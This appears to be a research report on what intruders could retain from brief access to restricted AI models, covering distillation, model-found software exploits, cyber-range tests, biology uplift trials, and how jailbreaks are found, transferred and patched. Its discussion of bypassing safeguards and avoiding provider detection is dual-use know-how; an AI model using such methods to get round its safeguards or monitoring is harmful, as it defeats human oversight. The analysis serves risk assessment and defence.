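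His reasons were partly about quantity. He thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and looked like the work of a small team. But he estimated that the much larger totals for Moonshot and MiniMax came to 150 to 400 billion tokens together, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at a similar stage of training, and he considered ten times that amount quite reasonable. So he agreed that data on this scale could meaningfully improve a model.

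Even at 20,000 tokens per answer, a brief manual collection of 7,000 answers would total 140 million tokens, less than 1% of the Olmo 3 set. Those answers might still improve one narrow skill, as the 1,000 examples in *s1* did, but they would hardly affect a general-purpose model.

Lambert also pointed out that the answers are difficult to use. Researchers have often found that data from a particular teacher unexpectedly makes a student worse, and working out why is itself a research problem. This is a bigger obstacle for a few amateurs than for a company that trains models every day. Specialists can get impressive results even from a small student. Yan, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba's cloud business trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a teacher's responses, and it beat several larger open models, including some with around 32 billion parameters (*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation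 for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, 2026).

His strongest argument was that the best models now need a great deal of reinforcement learning, and that most of its cost comes from generating attempts, which have to come from the model being trained. Another company's answers can't replace them. This argument is persuasive but incomplete, because Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation makes the later reinforcement learning more effective. A rival that starts with Claude's answers still has to pay to generate its own attempts, but it probably gains more from them.

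Events since February have weakened his argument about quantity. Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek in July was about 80 times the total he had dismissed, and its figures for Alibaba were even larger. These campaigns were big enough to matter by his own standard, although many of the exchanges were not training examples.

They don't show that the copying explains most of the rivals' progress. Lambert suspected that Chinese laboratories rely on other companies' models partly because they are short of chips, and paying for access to a model in effect rents computing power. On that view, distillation saves them money and time on work they already know how to do. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that distillation gives them abilities they would otherwise take much longer to develop. Lambert's view could be true of some skills and Anthropic's of others.

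The direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, and compare the two versions. Only the accused companies could do this with their own models and data, and they have little reason to publish the results.

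## What can outsiders produce while they have the model?

An outsider who wants to copy a model's abilities still has most of the work to do when access ends. They have to sort the answers, train a student model on them and find out whether the training helped. But someone who gets a software exploit from the model can use it immediately, and can still run it after the provider closes their account.

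Producing an exploit can also take far fewer queries than training a student model. Five people could collect 7,000 answers by hand in two weeks. Training on those answers would hardly affect a general-purpose student model, but one working exploit could give the five people control of other people's servers.

Other kinds of finished work take more effort to use. Someone with a list of software flaws still has to write an exploit for each one. A written plan, such as a laboratory protocol, is useful only to someone who can carry it out, and it may contain mistakes that nobody notices until later.

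### What Mythos Preview found in a month

Anthropic's own staff have published the most detailed account of what a restricted model can produce in a short time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes what a small team found in about a month. In each run, the team put the model on a machine cut off from the internet, gave it a program and its source code, asked it in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and then left it to work alone.

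One target was OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About 1,000 runs, costing less than $20,000 in total, produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines over a network. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on, cost about $10,000. They found a 16-year-old flaw, which the team thought would be hard to exploit, and several other important flaws.

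After several hours of searching, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote a working exploit for it with no human help. The exploit gave an attacker anywhere on the internet complete control of a FreeBSD machine running a common file-sharing service. An outsider who kept a copy of the exploit could have used it without further access to the model.

The team also tested the models on writing exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the team repeated the experiment.

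Mythos Preview failed to exploit some of the flaws it found. It found many in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, including some that an attacker could have triggered remotely. Even after several thousand scans, it had failed to exploit any of those remotely because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did write exploits that gave full control to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. It also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build a working exploit.

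Anthropic counted thousands of flaws that the model rated as high or critical severity. Outside contractors checked 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Those 198 may not be typical, since Anthropic sent its most serious finds for checking first.

### How much of this could an intruder repeat?

The run that found the worst OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would succeed. An outsider with time for 50 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had a 5% chance of including the successful one and could have expected about two of the lesser findings.

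A more determined outsider could do the whole search. Fifty programs working at once would finish 1,000 runs in 20 hours if each run took an hour, or in a little over three days if each took four hours. Two weeks is plenty of time. An organised criminal group could afford the $20,000, and might not have to pay it if it was using someone else's account.

Having the source code gave the team little advantage over outsiders, because anyone can download the code of OpenBSD, FreeBSD or Firefox. Mythos Preview could also work on commercial programs whose source code is secret, by first reconstructing a plausible version of the code. For the type of flaw the team mostly looked for, standard software can confirm that a crash is real, so an outsider would not always need an expert to tell real flaws from imaginary ones.

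Anthropic's staff had a large advantage because they had no reason to hide. They could send thousands of requests for security flaws from their own accounts, while an intruder who did the same would risk losing access within hours. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview in April reportedly avoided the subject altogether for this reason. Anthropic's team also had long experience of this kind of work, and software from earlier projects for running and checking attempts. An intruder would have to build or borrow all of that, preferably before gaining access.

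An outsider who ran out of time might still leave with useful unfinished work. An independent security company showed that Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, could also exploit the FreeBSD flaw, although it needed human guidance. A skilled outsider who left with only a description of the flaw could therefore have used a public model to exploit it. The same description would have been much less useful to a novice.

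### Did it break into classified systems "in hours"?

The most dramatic claim about Mythos is still that it got into nearly all US classified systems "in hours". Senator Warner attributed this claim to the head of the NSA in June.

A US official, speaking anonymously, gave the Associated Press a more modest version on 23 June, saying that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and neither has published the results. The official's version seems more likely to be accurate, because the official was describing the test itself, while the senator was passing on a short remark from someone else. It also fits Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview discovered many flaws in Linux that it could not exploit.

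*Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a red-team exercise, in which the owner of a system invites people to attack it. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies ran it under Project Glasswing. The testers had permission to examine systems that governments normally keep separate from the public internet. An outsider with a stolen Mythos login would have had the same model but could not have looked for flaws in those systems, because they could not have connected to them or seen their software.

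### Taking over a network for $168

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that examines leading AI models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into and take over. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It followed many of the defensive practices that security experts recommend, and it lacked the weak route that AISI staff had planted in earlier ranges for the model to find.

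AISI tested three OpenAI models. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped in any run. Both successful models formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

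The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first getting inside the company's network. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice and respond to an intrusion. It was also smaller than most company networks. It had no cloud systems or real employees, which may have made the task harder in one respect by leaving fewer ways in.

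An outsider attacking a real company would have to get that first foothold and avoid the company's security team. Tests by Irregular, a company that assesses AI models' security skills, suggest that avoiding detection is a real obstacle. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on separate exercises in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on exercises in avoiding detection. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems inconsistent with AISI's result, but the two organisations used different tests and may mean different things by "hardened". The models in AISI's test also began with that accidental head start.

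Safeguards would stop only some outsiders. OpenAI offers approved security users a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra through its Daybreak programme, and monitors how they use it. Someone who took over one of those accounts would have conditions much closer to AISI's than an ordinary subscriber would, at least until OpenAI noticed.

Breaking into a network also differs from writing an exploit because the outsider needs the model until the job is done. A provider that cut off access after ten hours would have interrupted most of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. After a successful run, though, the outsider might still have stolen files, passwords and any tools the model had built, even without further access. The median run time was 15.4 hours, so one day of unnoticed access could be enough.

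AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", since passing a test shows only that a model is at least that good. This is a fair point about the model's ability, but the test had no defenders, which still matters when estimating what an intruder could do to a real company.

### How an exploit loses its value

An exploit is most valuable while nobody else knows about the flaw it uses. Once the software's maintainers learn of the flaw, they write a fix, called a patch. The exploit then works on fewer and fewer machines as users install the patch.

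Suppose an outsider leaves with an exploit, the maintainers release a patch 60 days later, and half of the remaining unpatched machines install it every 30 days after that. The exploit works on every affected machine for the first 60 days, on half of them at day 90 and on an eighth at day 150. These numbers are only an illustration, but the exploit stays useful through two separate delays, one until a patch exists and another until people install it.

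Anthropic's experience gives some idea of the first delay. When it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Many maintainers had probably not yet heard about their flaws, because Anthropic had been searching for only about a month and had human experts check the most serious reports before sending them. Its policy is to publish the details no later than 135 days after reporting a flaw, which would be 20 August for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement. An outsider who found the same flaw in April could have had several months to use it.

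If nobody reports the flaw, the first delay has no limit. The flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD had survived for 16 to 27 years, although many people had examined all three. Flaws like these are unlikely to last as long now, because defenders are searching the same programs with the same kinds of model. Glasswing's partners were using Mythos Preview on important software from the start, so they could easily find whatever an intruder had found. Flaws in obscure programs that no partner was examining would probably last longer.

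The second delay is the "patch gap" that Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They write that N-days, which are publicly known flaws that some users haven't yet patched, cause a large fraction of real-world harm and are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch helps attackers locate the flaw.

Mythos Preview makes the delay between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous. Carlini and colleagues gave it 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. So when a patch comes out, anyone with a strong enough model may be able to produce an exploit before slower organisations have installed the patch. An intruder who already had the exploit then loses most of their lead, even though the exploit still works on unpatched machines.

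Software makers have been patching much faster since the spring. By November, major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave these figures in a speech reported by Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Faster patching shortens the first delay, but it may lengthen the second, because organisations have far more patches to install. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* had already urged them to prepare. After the Zero Energy result, the agency told them to install patches within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

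No good public figure exists for how quickly organisations install patches on average, so nobody can reliably estimate how long a stolen exploit keeps working. An exploit an intruder obtained from Mythos Preview in April would very likely still have worked in May. By December, its value would depend on whether anyone else had found the flaw and on how carefully the target installed its updates.

### Could a public model have done the same?

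An exploit that still works counts as uplift only if the outsider could not have produced it with a publicly available model. The security executives who protested the June order made roughly this argument.

AISI's tests partly supported them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a long simulated attack on a company network with no active defences. It was on general sale by June, so Mythos Preview was clearly ahead for a couple of months at most.

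Public models have improved further since then. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and developers. OpenAI reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit known software flaws. Someone who broke into Mythos Preview today would probably get no more raw hacking ability than OpenAI already sells to the public.

But the public version of a model has safeguards, which make it a less useful alternative for attackers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose those tests, so the refusal rate could be lower against new tricks. Still, the safeguards make GPT-6 Astra a much worse tool for most attackers than one would expect from its ExploitBench score. An outsider who reached a version with fewer safeguards would gain mainly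 from that difference, even if the underlying model were the same.

Attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models because they can run these models on their own machines. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the newer estimate held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have reached its April level between August and November 2026. But AISI cautions against this prediction because its data ended in February, before the sudden improvement that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

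Many attackers don't need an advanced model or a new exploit. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as using exposed passwords. A restricted model adds little against a company with such poor security. It helps more against well-maintained software, where the attacker needs a new exploit.

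By early November, officials had not seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in patches. This is mildly reassuring, given that GPT-5.5 had been on sale for months. Safeguards may be working, or attackers may have been slow to change their methods. The lack of a matching rise is little evidence about what a capable government could do, since it would have good reason to save its best exploits for important targets and use them quietly.

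On balance, the argument from public models is strong for an incident several months after a model first appears, but weak for one in the first few weeks. An outsider who had Mythos Preview in mid-April could obtain an exploit that no public model was likely to produce at the time, and the damage might already have happened by the time public models caught up.

### What novices gained in biology

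In biology, the equivalent of an exploit would be complete and correct instructions for making something dangerous. A model can write instructions in minutes, but someone then has to carry them out in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of how much models help with that practical work. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks involved in producing a virus. The organisers gave 77 of them access to language models from mid-2025, while the other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed three central tasks: growing cells, copying pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

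Four of the 77 people with a model succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without one (6.6%). The models therefore gave no measurable uplift on the full sequence, but nine successes are too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without a model to 2.6 times that rate, so a fairly large benefit remains possible.

Access to models may have helped with individual steps. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant when the analysis included everyone. Among participants who finished the study, 80% of those with a model succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without. This result is suggestive at best, because it was a secondary result and excluding dropouts can distort a comparison.

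Models helped far more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written questions and programming problems in biology. Those with only the internet got about 5% right, while those with language models got more than 17%. On a virology test, the scores were 5.1% and 27.7%. The study came out in February 2026, so its models were older than Mythos Preview.

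These findings are compatible, because answering questions about an experiment takes different skills from performing it. A novice can copy a correct answer from a model without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice has to handle small quantities of liquid accurately, keep cells alive and free of contamination, and recognise when something looks wrong. Written advice helps with some of this, but people mostly learn it by practising.

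Both trials also compared using a model with using only the internet. An outsider who gets into a restricted model could have used a public one, so they would gain less than the trials suggest if the restricted model were the same as those tested. Anthropic's protocol-writing experiment also compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, which is closer to an outsider's real choice, and the improvement was modest.

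### Why a few days of advice add less in a laboratory

An outsider can test a software exploit within minutes. If it fails, they can show the model what happened and ask for a corrected version. They may make dozens of attempts in a day, and by the time access ends, they know whether the exploit works.

Biological experiments are much slower, since cells take days to grow and a mistake in the first step may not show until a much later step. Someone with five days of access could get a long written plan, but they would probably lose access before they had any results to ask the model about. They would then have to use a public model to solve problems with the experiment, when they most needed good advice. The restricted model's uplift would be limited to the plan.

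Outsiders could ask in advance about everything that might go wrong, and a good model would predict many of the problems. But it could not predict which mistakes a particular person would make. A longer list of possible problems also gives a novice more to choose from without helping them tell which one has occurred. Outsiders would also need materials and equipment, which a model cannot supply through a text interface.

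These limits apply less to people who already work in a laboratory. A trained team has the equipment and practical skills, and might be stuck on one problem that a strong model could solve in an afternoon. The answer would be a lasting gain, much like an exploit. Neither trial rules this out, because both studied novices. Experts also have better alternatives, including colleagues and the scientific literature, so the restricted model would help only if it offered something that those sources and the public models did not.

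Newer models may also help novices more than mid-2025 models did, especially if users can send photographs of their work and ask what went wrong. This help requires continued access, so it would add far more to what someone could achieve in a year of use than to what they would retain after a single week.

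## Do prompting methods found in a short window stay useful?

An outsider who does not obtain an exploit or a laboratory plan may still learn how to get better work out of the model. Some of that knowledge is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and repeated attempts that get the model's best performance on tasks it will already do. The rest is jailbreaks, which get the model to do tasks it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks usually go out of date faster because providers look for them and try to block them, while they have no reason to stop good elicitation.

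### How much elicitation adds

Much of the benefit comes from the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and divide a job into steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares basic scaffolds with the best ones on a public test of software engineering. The best scaffolds' advantage peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

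AISI's staff also spent two weeks, about as long as the Discord group is known to have had Mythos Preview, improving a scaffold for cybersecurity work. They refined the model's instructions, gave it better tools and changed how it handled long tasks. The model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. It also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised scaffold needed.

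Outsiders run a scaffold on their own computers, so they keep it when access ends and can connect it to a public model. But it may not stay very useful for long. By 2025, AISI saw signs that the advantage of elaborate scaffolds was shrinking, although it couldn't rule out other explanations, such as the test having become too easy. When Anthropic's team later used Mythos Preview to search for flaws, it used only a one-paragraph prompt.

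Repeated attempts can add even more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Irregular tested the model on ten long attack scenarios. The model solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, with an average success rate of 27%. An outsider gains little lasting knowledge from this, because each new attempt requires access to the model and everyone already knows to try again.

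### Do tuned prompts work on other models?

The exact wording of a prompt carries over unreliably. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* took prompts tuned for chess puzzles on one model and used them unchanged on others. Of 49 such transfers, 31 improved the second model's accuracy, 16 reduced it and two made no difference. The prompt that helped its own model most reduced accuracy for five other models, while a different model's prompt helped all seven others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no benefit on average. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4%.

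The content of the prompts probably explains part of the difference. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) tested prompts that contained general strategies for answering questions about images. Prompts developed on three models were tested on a fourth, and all of them beat a prompt that a rival method had tuned for that model, by 1.2 to 2.8 points. The prompt that the strategy-based method developed on the fourth model itself did best. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found the same pattern with text models, where tuned prompts usually helped other models, but by less than they helped the original one.

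Prompts cut to the minimum that one model needs can be much more fragile. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), a prompt shortened on one small model averaged 96.7% accuracy on five others. A prompt shortened on another model failed on all five.

So an outsider with a few days of access would do better to record which strategies worked than to save hundreds of finely tuned prompts. The strategies most likely to stay useful are general ones, which are also the least likely to count as uplift because other people can discover them on public models.

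### How long does an expert need to find a jailbreak?

AISI has tested the safeguards of many leading models and, according to its trends report, found a universal jailbreak for every one. The forbidden information these jailbreaks drew out was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given. The time needed to find them has varied widely.

| Model tested | Type of harmful request | Expert time |
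|---|---|---|
| A leading system from 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later | Biological | over 7 hours |
| A model discussed in December 2025 | Biological | about 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harms | about 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | about 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 | Cyber | often within hours |

In the ten-minute biological test, the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour test required a new jailbreak. The December figures come from the red-team lead at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *State of Jailbreaks*, who also said that the latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, which depended mostly on how much work the company had put into its safeguards.

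The figures suggest that companies extended strong protection from biology to cybersecurity between 2025 and 2026. They don't show a steady rise in the time an expert needs, which stayed within about a working day until the summer. The comparison is rough because AISI had more help in the later tests. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave the testers the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its monitoring system and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. An ordinary attacker would have none of this and would probably need longer. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

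The results for GPT-6 Astra in September look like a larger improvement. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria of substantially increasing forbidden abilities while doing little damage to the model's performance. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks, including some that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Automation may reduce the expert time needed to find jailbreaks. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

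Claims about Fable 5 show why a single figure can mislead. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic responded to one such claim by saying the supposed jailbreak was not a real one. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Someone may get one blocked answer within days from a model with no known universal jailbreak. On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and announced a programme for outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks.

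An expert with a few days of access to most of the models in AISI's tests would therefore have had time to find a broadly useful jailbreak. Fable 5 was probably much harder to jailbreak. Five people working eight hours a day for two weeks would spend 560 hours, far less than the thousands of hours Anthropic and its testers had already spent without success.

### How often do jailbreaks carry over?

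Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much it matters that the two models share an origin. They took 75 small models that had only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They gave two copies of each the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

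A jailbreak prompt counted as reliable if it worked on a model at least nine times in ten. A prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable on the other copy of the same pretrained model in 75% of cases. This fell to 61% for a model pretrained separately on the same data, and to 59% for one pretrained on different data. The same attack type, out of 91, was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretrained model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data.

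Even the largest of these models had only a billion parameters, and all had similar safety training. Many of the test prompts also worked on most of them, so jailbreaks appear to transfer more easily than they would between well-defended commercial models. The comparison between pairs is more useful than the percentages, and it suggests that a jailbreak is most likely to survive an update that keeps the same underlying model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, likewise found that transfer depends on the strength of the jailbreak and on how similarly the two models represent text internally.

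Attacks succeed less often when they are moved between unrelated models. *SoK* (2026), a survey, tested several attacks on three open-weight models after developing the attacks on other models. The attack that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average.

OpenAI's results show how quickly old jailbreaks can stop working when a company trains against them. OpenAI collected prompts that its attack programs had designed to defeat earlier models, then measured how often each model refused them. For high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts, while GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, refused 97.3%. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refused 85.8% and 73.8%, so about a quarter of the old prompts still worked on GPT-6 Luna.

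The prompts were chosen for their success against older models, so some decline was likely in any case. But half of them came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used in training, which suggests that Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it was trained on. The tests also left out the filters that OpenAI applies for public users. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an independent test, also found that fixed methods of disguising requests almost never worked on Anthropic's models. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

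An unreliable jailbreak is also much less useful for a long cyberattack than for a single question. OpenAI says meaningful help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If a jailbreak worked on 90% of exchanges and one block ended the job, the chance of getting through 50 exchanges would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Attackers can sometimes retry after a block, but each retry takes time and gives the provider another chance to notice them.

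### How soon do providers close jailbreaks?

Providers have usually responded to a reported jailbreak within weeks. Less than three weeks after the government's June directive, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the technique that prompted it. Private testers began attacking GPT-5.6 Sol on 3 June, and OpenAI says it had dealt with all their findings before it launched the model in the summer.

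It is harder to tell whether these fixes stop close variants of the jailbreaks. After AISI bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify the final version. OpenAI also worked to block each jailbreak that AISI reported in GPT-5.6 Sol, yet AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Results had improved by September. When OpenAI tried the earlier cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of them on Astra, none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark.

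All of these jailbreaks had been reported. An intruder would keep theirs secret, so the provider would have to find it in its logs, discover it independently or block it by accident through a general improvement. Nobody outside the companies can say how long that usually takes. A secret jailbreak could easily outlast a reported one, especially if the intruder rarely used it.

### Practising before a public release

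Brief access to a restricted model may be most useful to someone who expects the developer to release a similar model later. For example, almost any elicitation method that worked on Mythos 5 should work on Fable 5 for permitted tasks, because the underlying model is the same. Someone who had practised on Mythos 5 would be productive on the first day of public access to Fable 5, though this advantage would shrink as other users learned the same methods.

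Practice at jailbreaking is more seriously limited by which version of the model an intruder reaches. Someone using a vetted partner's account, which has fewer safeguards, could learn to get excellent exploits from the model without learning anything about the classifiers that will protect the public version. To practise against those classifiers, they would need access to a test version with the full safeguards.

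Even then, the head start may be small. If an expert can defeat a new model's safeguards within seven hours of its release, practising beforehand saves about seven hours. The head start is larger for a model as hard to jailbreak as Fable 5, but an intruder is also much less likely to jailbreak it in a short window. The provider may also change its safeguards before launch, as OpenAI did repeatedly with GPT-5.6 Sol.

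### Using one model to attack another

An outsider could also ask a restricted model to look for weaknesses in other models' safeguards. OpenAI already does something similar with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI's older models refuse few of the resulting prompts, which shows that the approach can work. The jailbreaks would remain useful after access to the restricted model ended, because they would target models that anyone can use.

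A broad search can take a lot of computing power, however. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, equivalent to running 80 GPUs for a year. The best jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's capabilities. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards active, the jailbroken model solved 10%, and after further fixes it solved none.

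OpenAI's search had access to internal information that an outsider would lack. It also used purpose-built attackers, so its results don't show how much better a restricted general-purpose model would be than a public one at finding attacks. An outsider would gain most by attacking well-defended commercial models, since open-weight models don't need to be jailbroken.

### Skill lasts longer than a list of prompts

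The best argument that this knowledge lasts comes from professional testers. OpenAI says that the organisations it hires repeatedly build up knowledge of its safeguards and refine their methods over several launches, so they begin work on each new model with some of what they need. Someone who has spent two weeks learning how a company's models respond would keep some of that skill even if every prompt they saved stopped working.

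But professional testers build their skill through repeated access and detailed feedback, while an intruder may get only one short period of access without detailed feedback. A skilled intruder probably already knew most of what they needed and could have kept practising on public models. So the lasting gain from prompting methods is likely to be modest for most outsiders. The main exception is a secret jailbreak for a strong public model, which could be valuable for weeks or months.

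Even a jailbreak that keeps working loses value as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it before anyone else knew about it would have been very serious, but the same jailbreak would now give an attacker nothing new because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

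## What can outsiders learn about how capable the model is?

Anyone who uses a restricted model, even for an hour, forms some idea of how capable it is. That knowledge can be useful even if they leave with no exploits, jailbreaks or training data.

A rival developer learns that a capability is achievable. Researchers may spend months on an approach without knowing whether it will work, and seeing another company's model succeed removes some of that doubt and suggests where to put money and staff. An attacker wants to know whether fuller access, such as a better account or a copy of the weights, would be worth the effort of getting it. The public relies mainly on developers for information about models that hardly anyone else can use, and an outsider's experience might confirm or contradict the developers' claims.

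Developers treat some of this knowledge as a trade secret. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence probably came from inside the company, so outsiders could not have obtained it by prompting the model.

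### What a few trials can show

Suppose an outsider asks a model to write an exploit for a particular program, and it fails *n* times. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

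After 30 failures, the success rate could still be about 10%, and after 300, about 1%. The shortcut is less accurate for very small samples. By the exact formula, the rate could still be as high as 26% after ten failures, a result that a casual user might find convincing.

Even a 1% success rate is enough for an attacker who can automate the work, since another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Rarer successes can matter too. Anthropic's staff found the worst OpenBSD flaw in one of about 1,000 runs.

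A verified success is much more informative than a failure because it proves that the model has the ability, though it doesn't establish how reliable that ability is. If a model succeeds in three out of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

An outsider also has to check whether a model's success reflects skill or memory, and could easily confuse the two when testing it on a famous puzzle or an old software flaw. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the software flaws in the test might have appeared in the model's training data. It built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) during the test.

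Brief access is better for catching a developer that understates a model's abilities than one that exaggerates them. One success refutes a developer's claim that its model can't do something, but if the developer claims that it can, 30 failures may only mean that it does so rarely. A claim of a high success rate is easier to test. If a model succeeded half the time, ten attempts would all fail only about one time in 1,000, provided the outsider used the same set-up as the developer.

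### Failures depend on the set-up

The *p* in the formula is the success rate for one combination of model, prompt, tools and token limit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about ability that leaves out these details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites 2024 work by METR in which, on some agentic tasks, changing the elicitation mattered much more than changing the model version. Someone who runs a poor prompt 300 times without success has good evidence that the prompt rarely works, but little evidence about whether the model could succeed with a better one.

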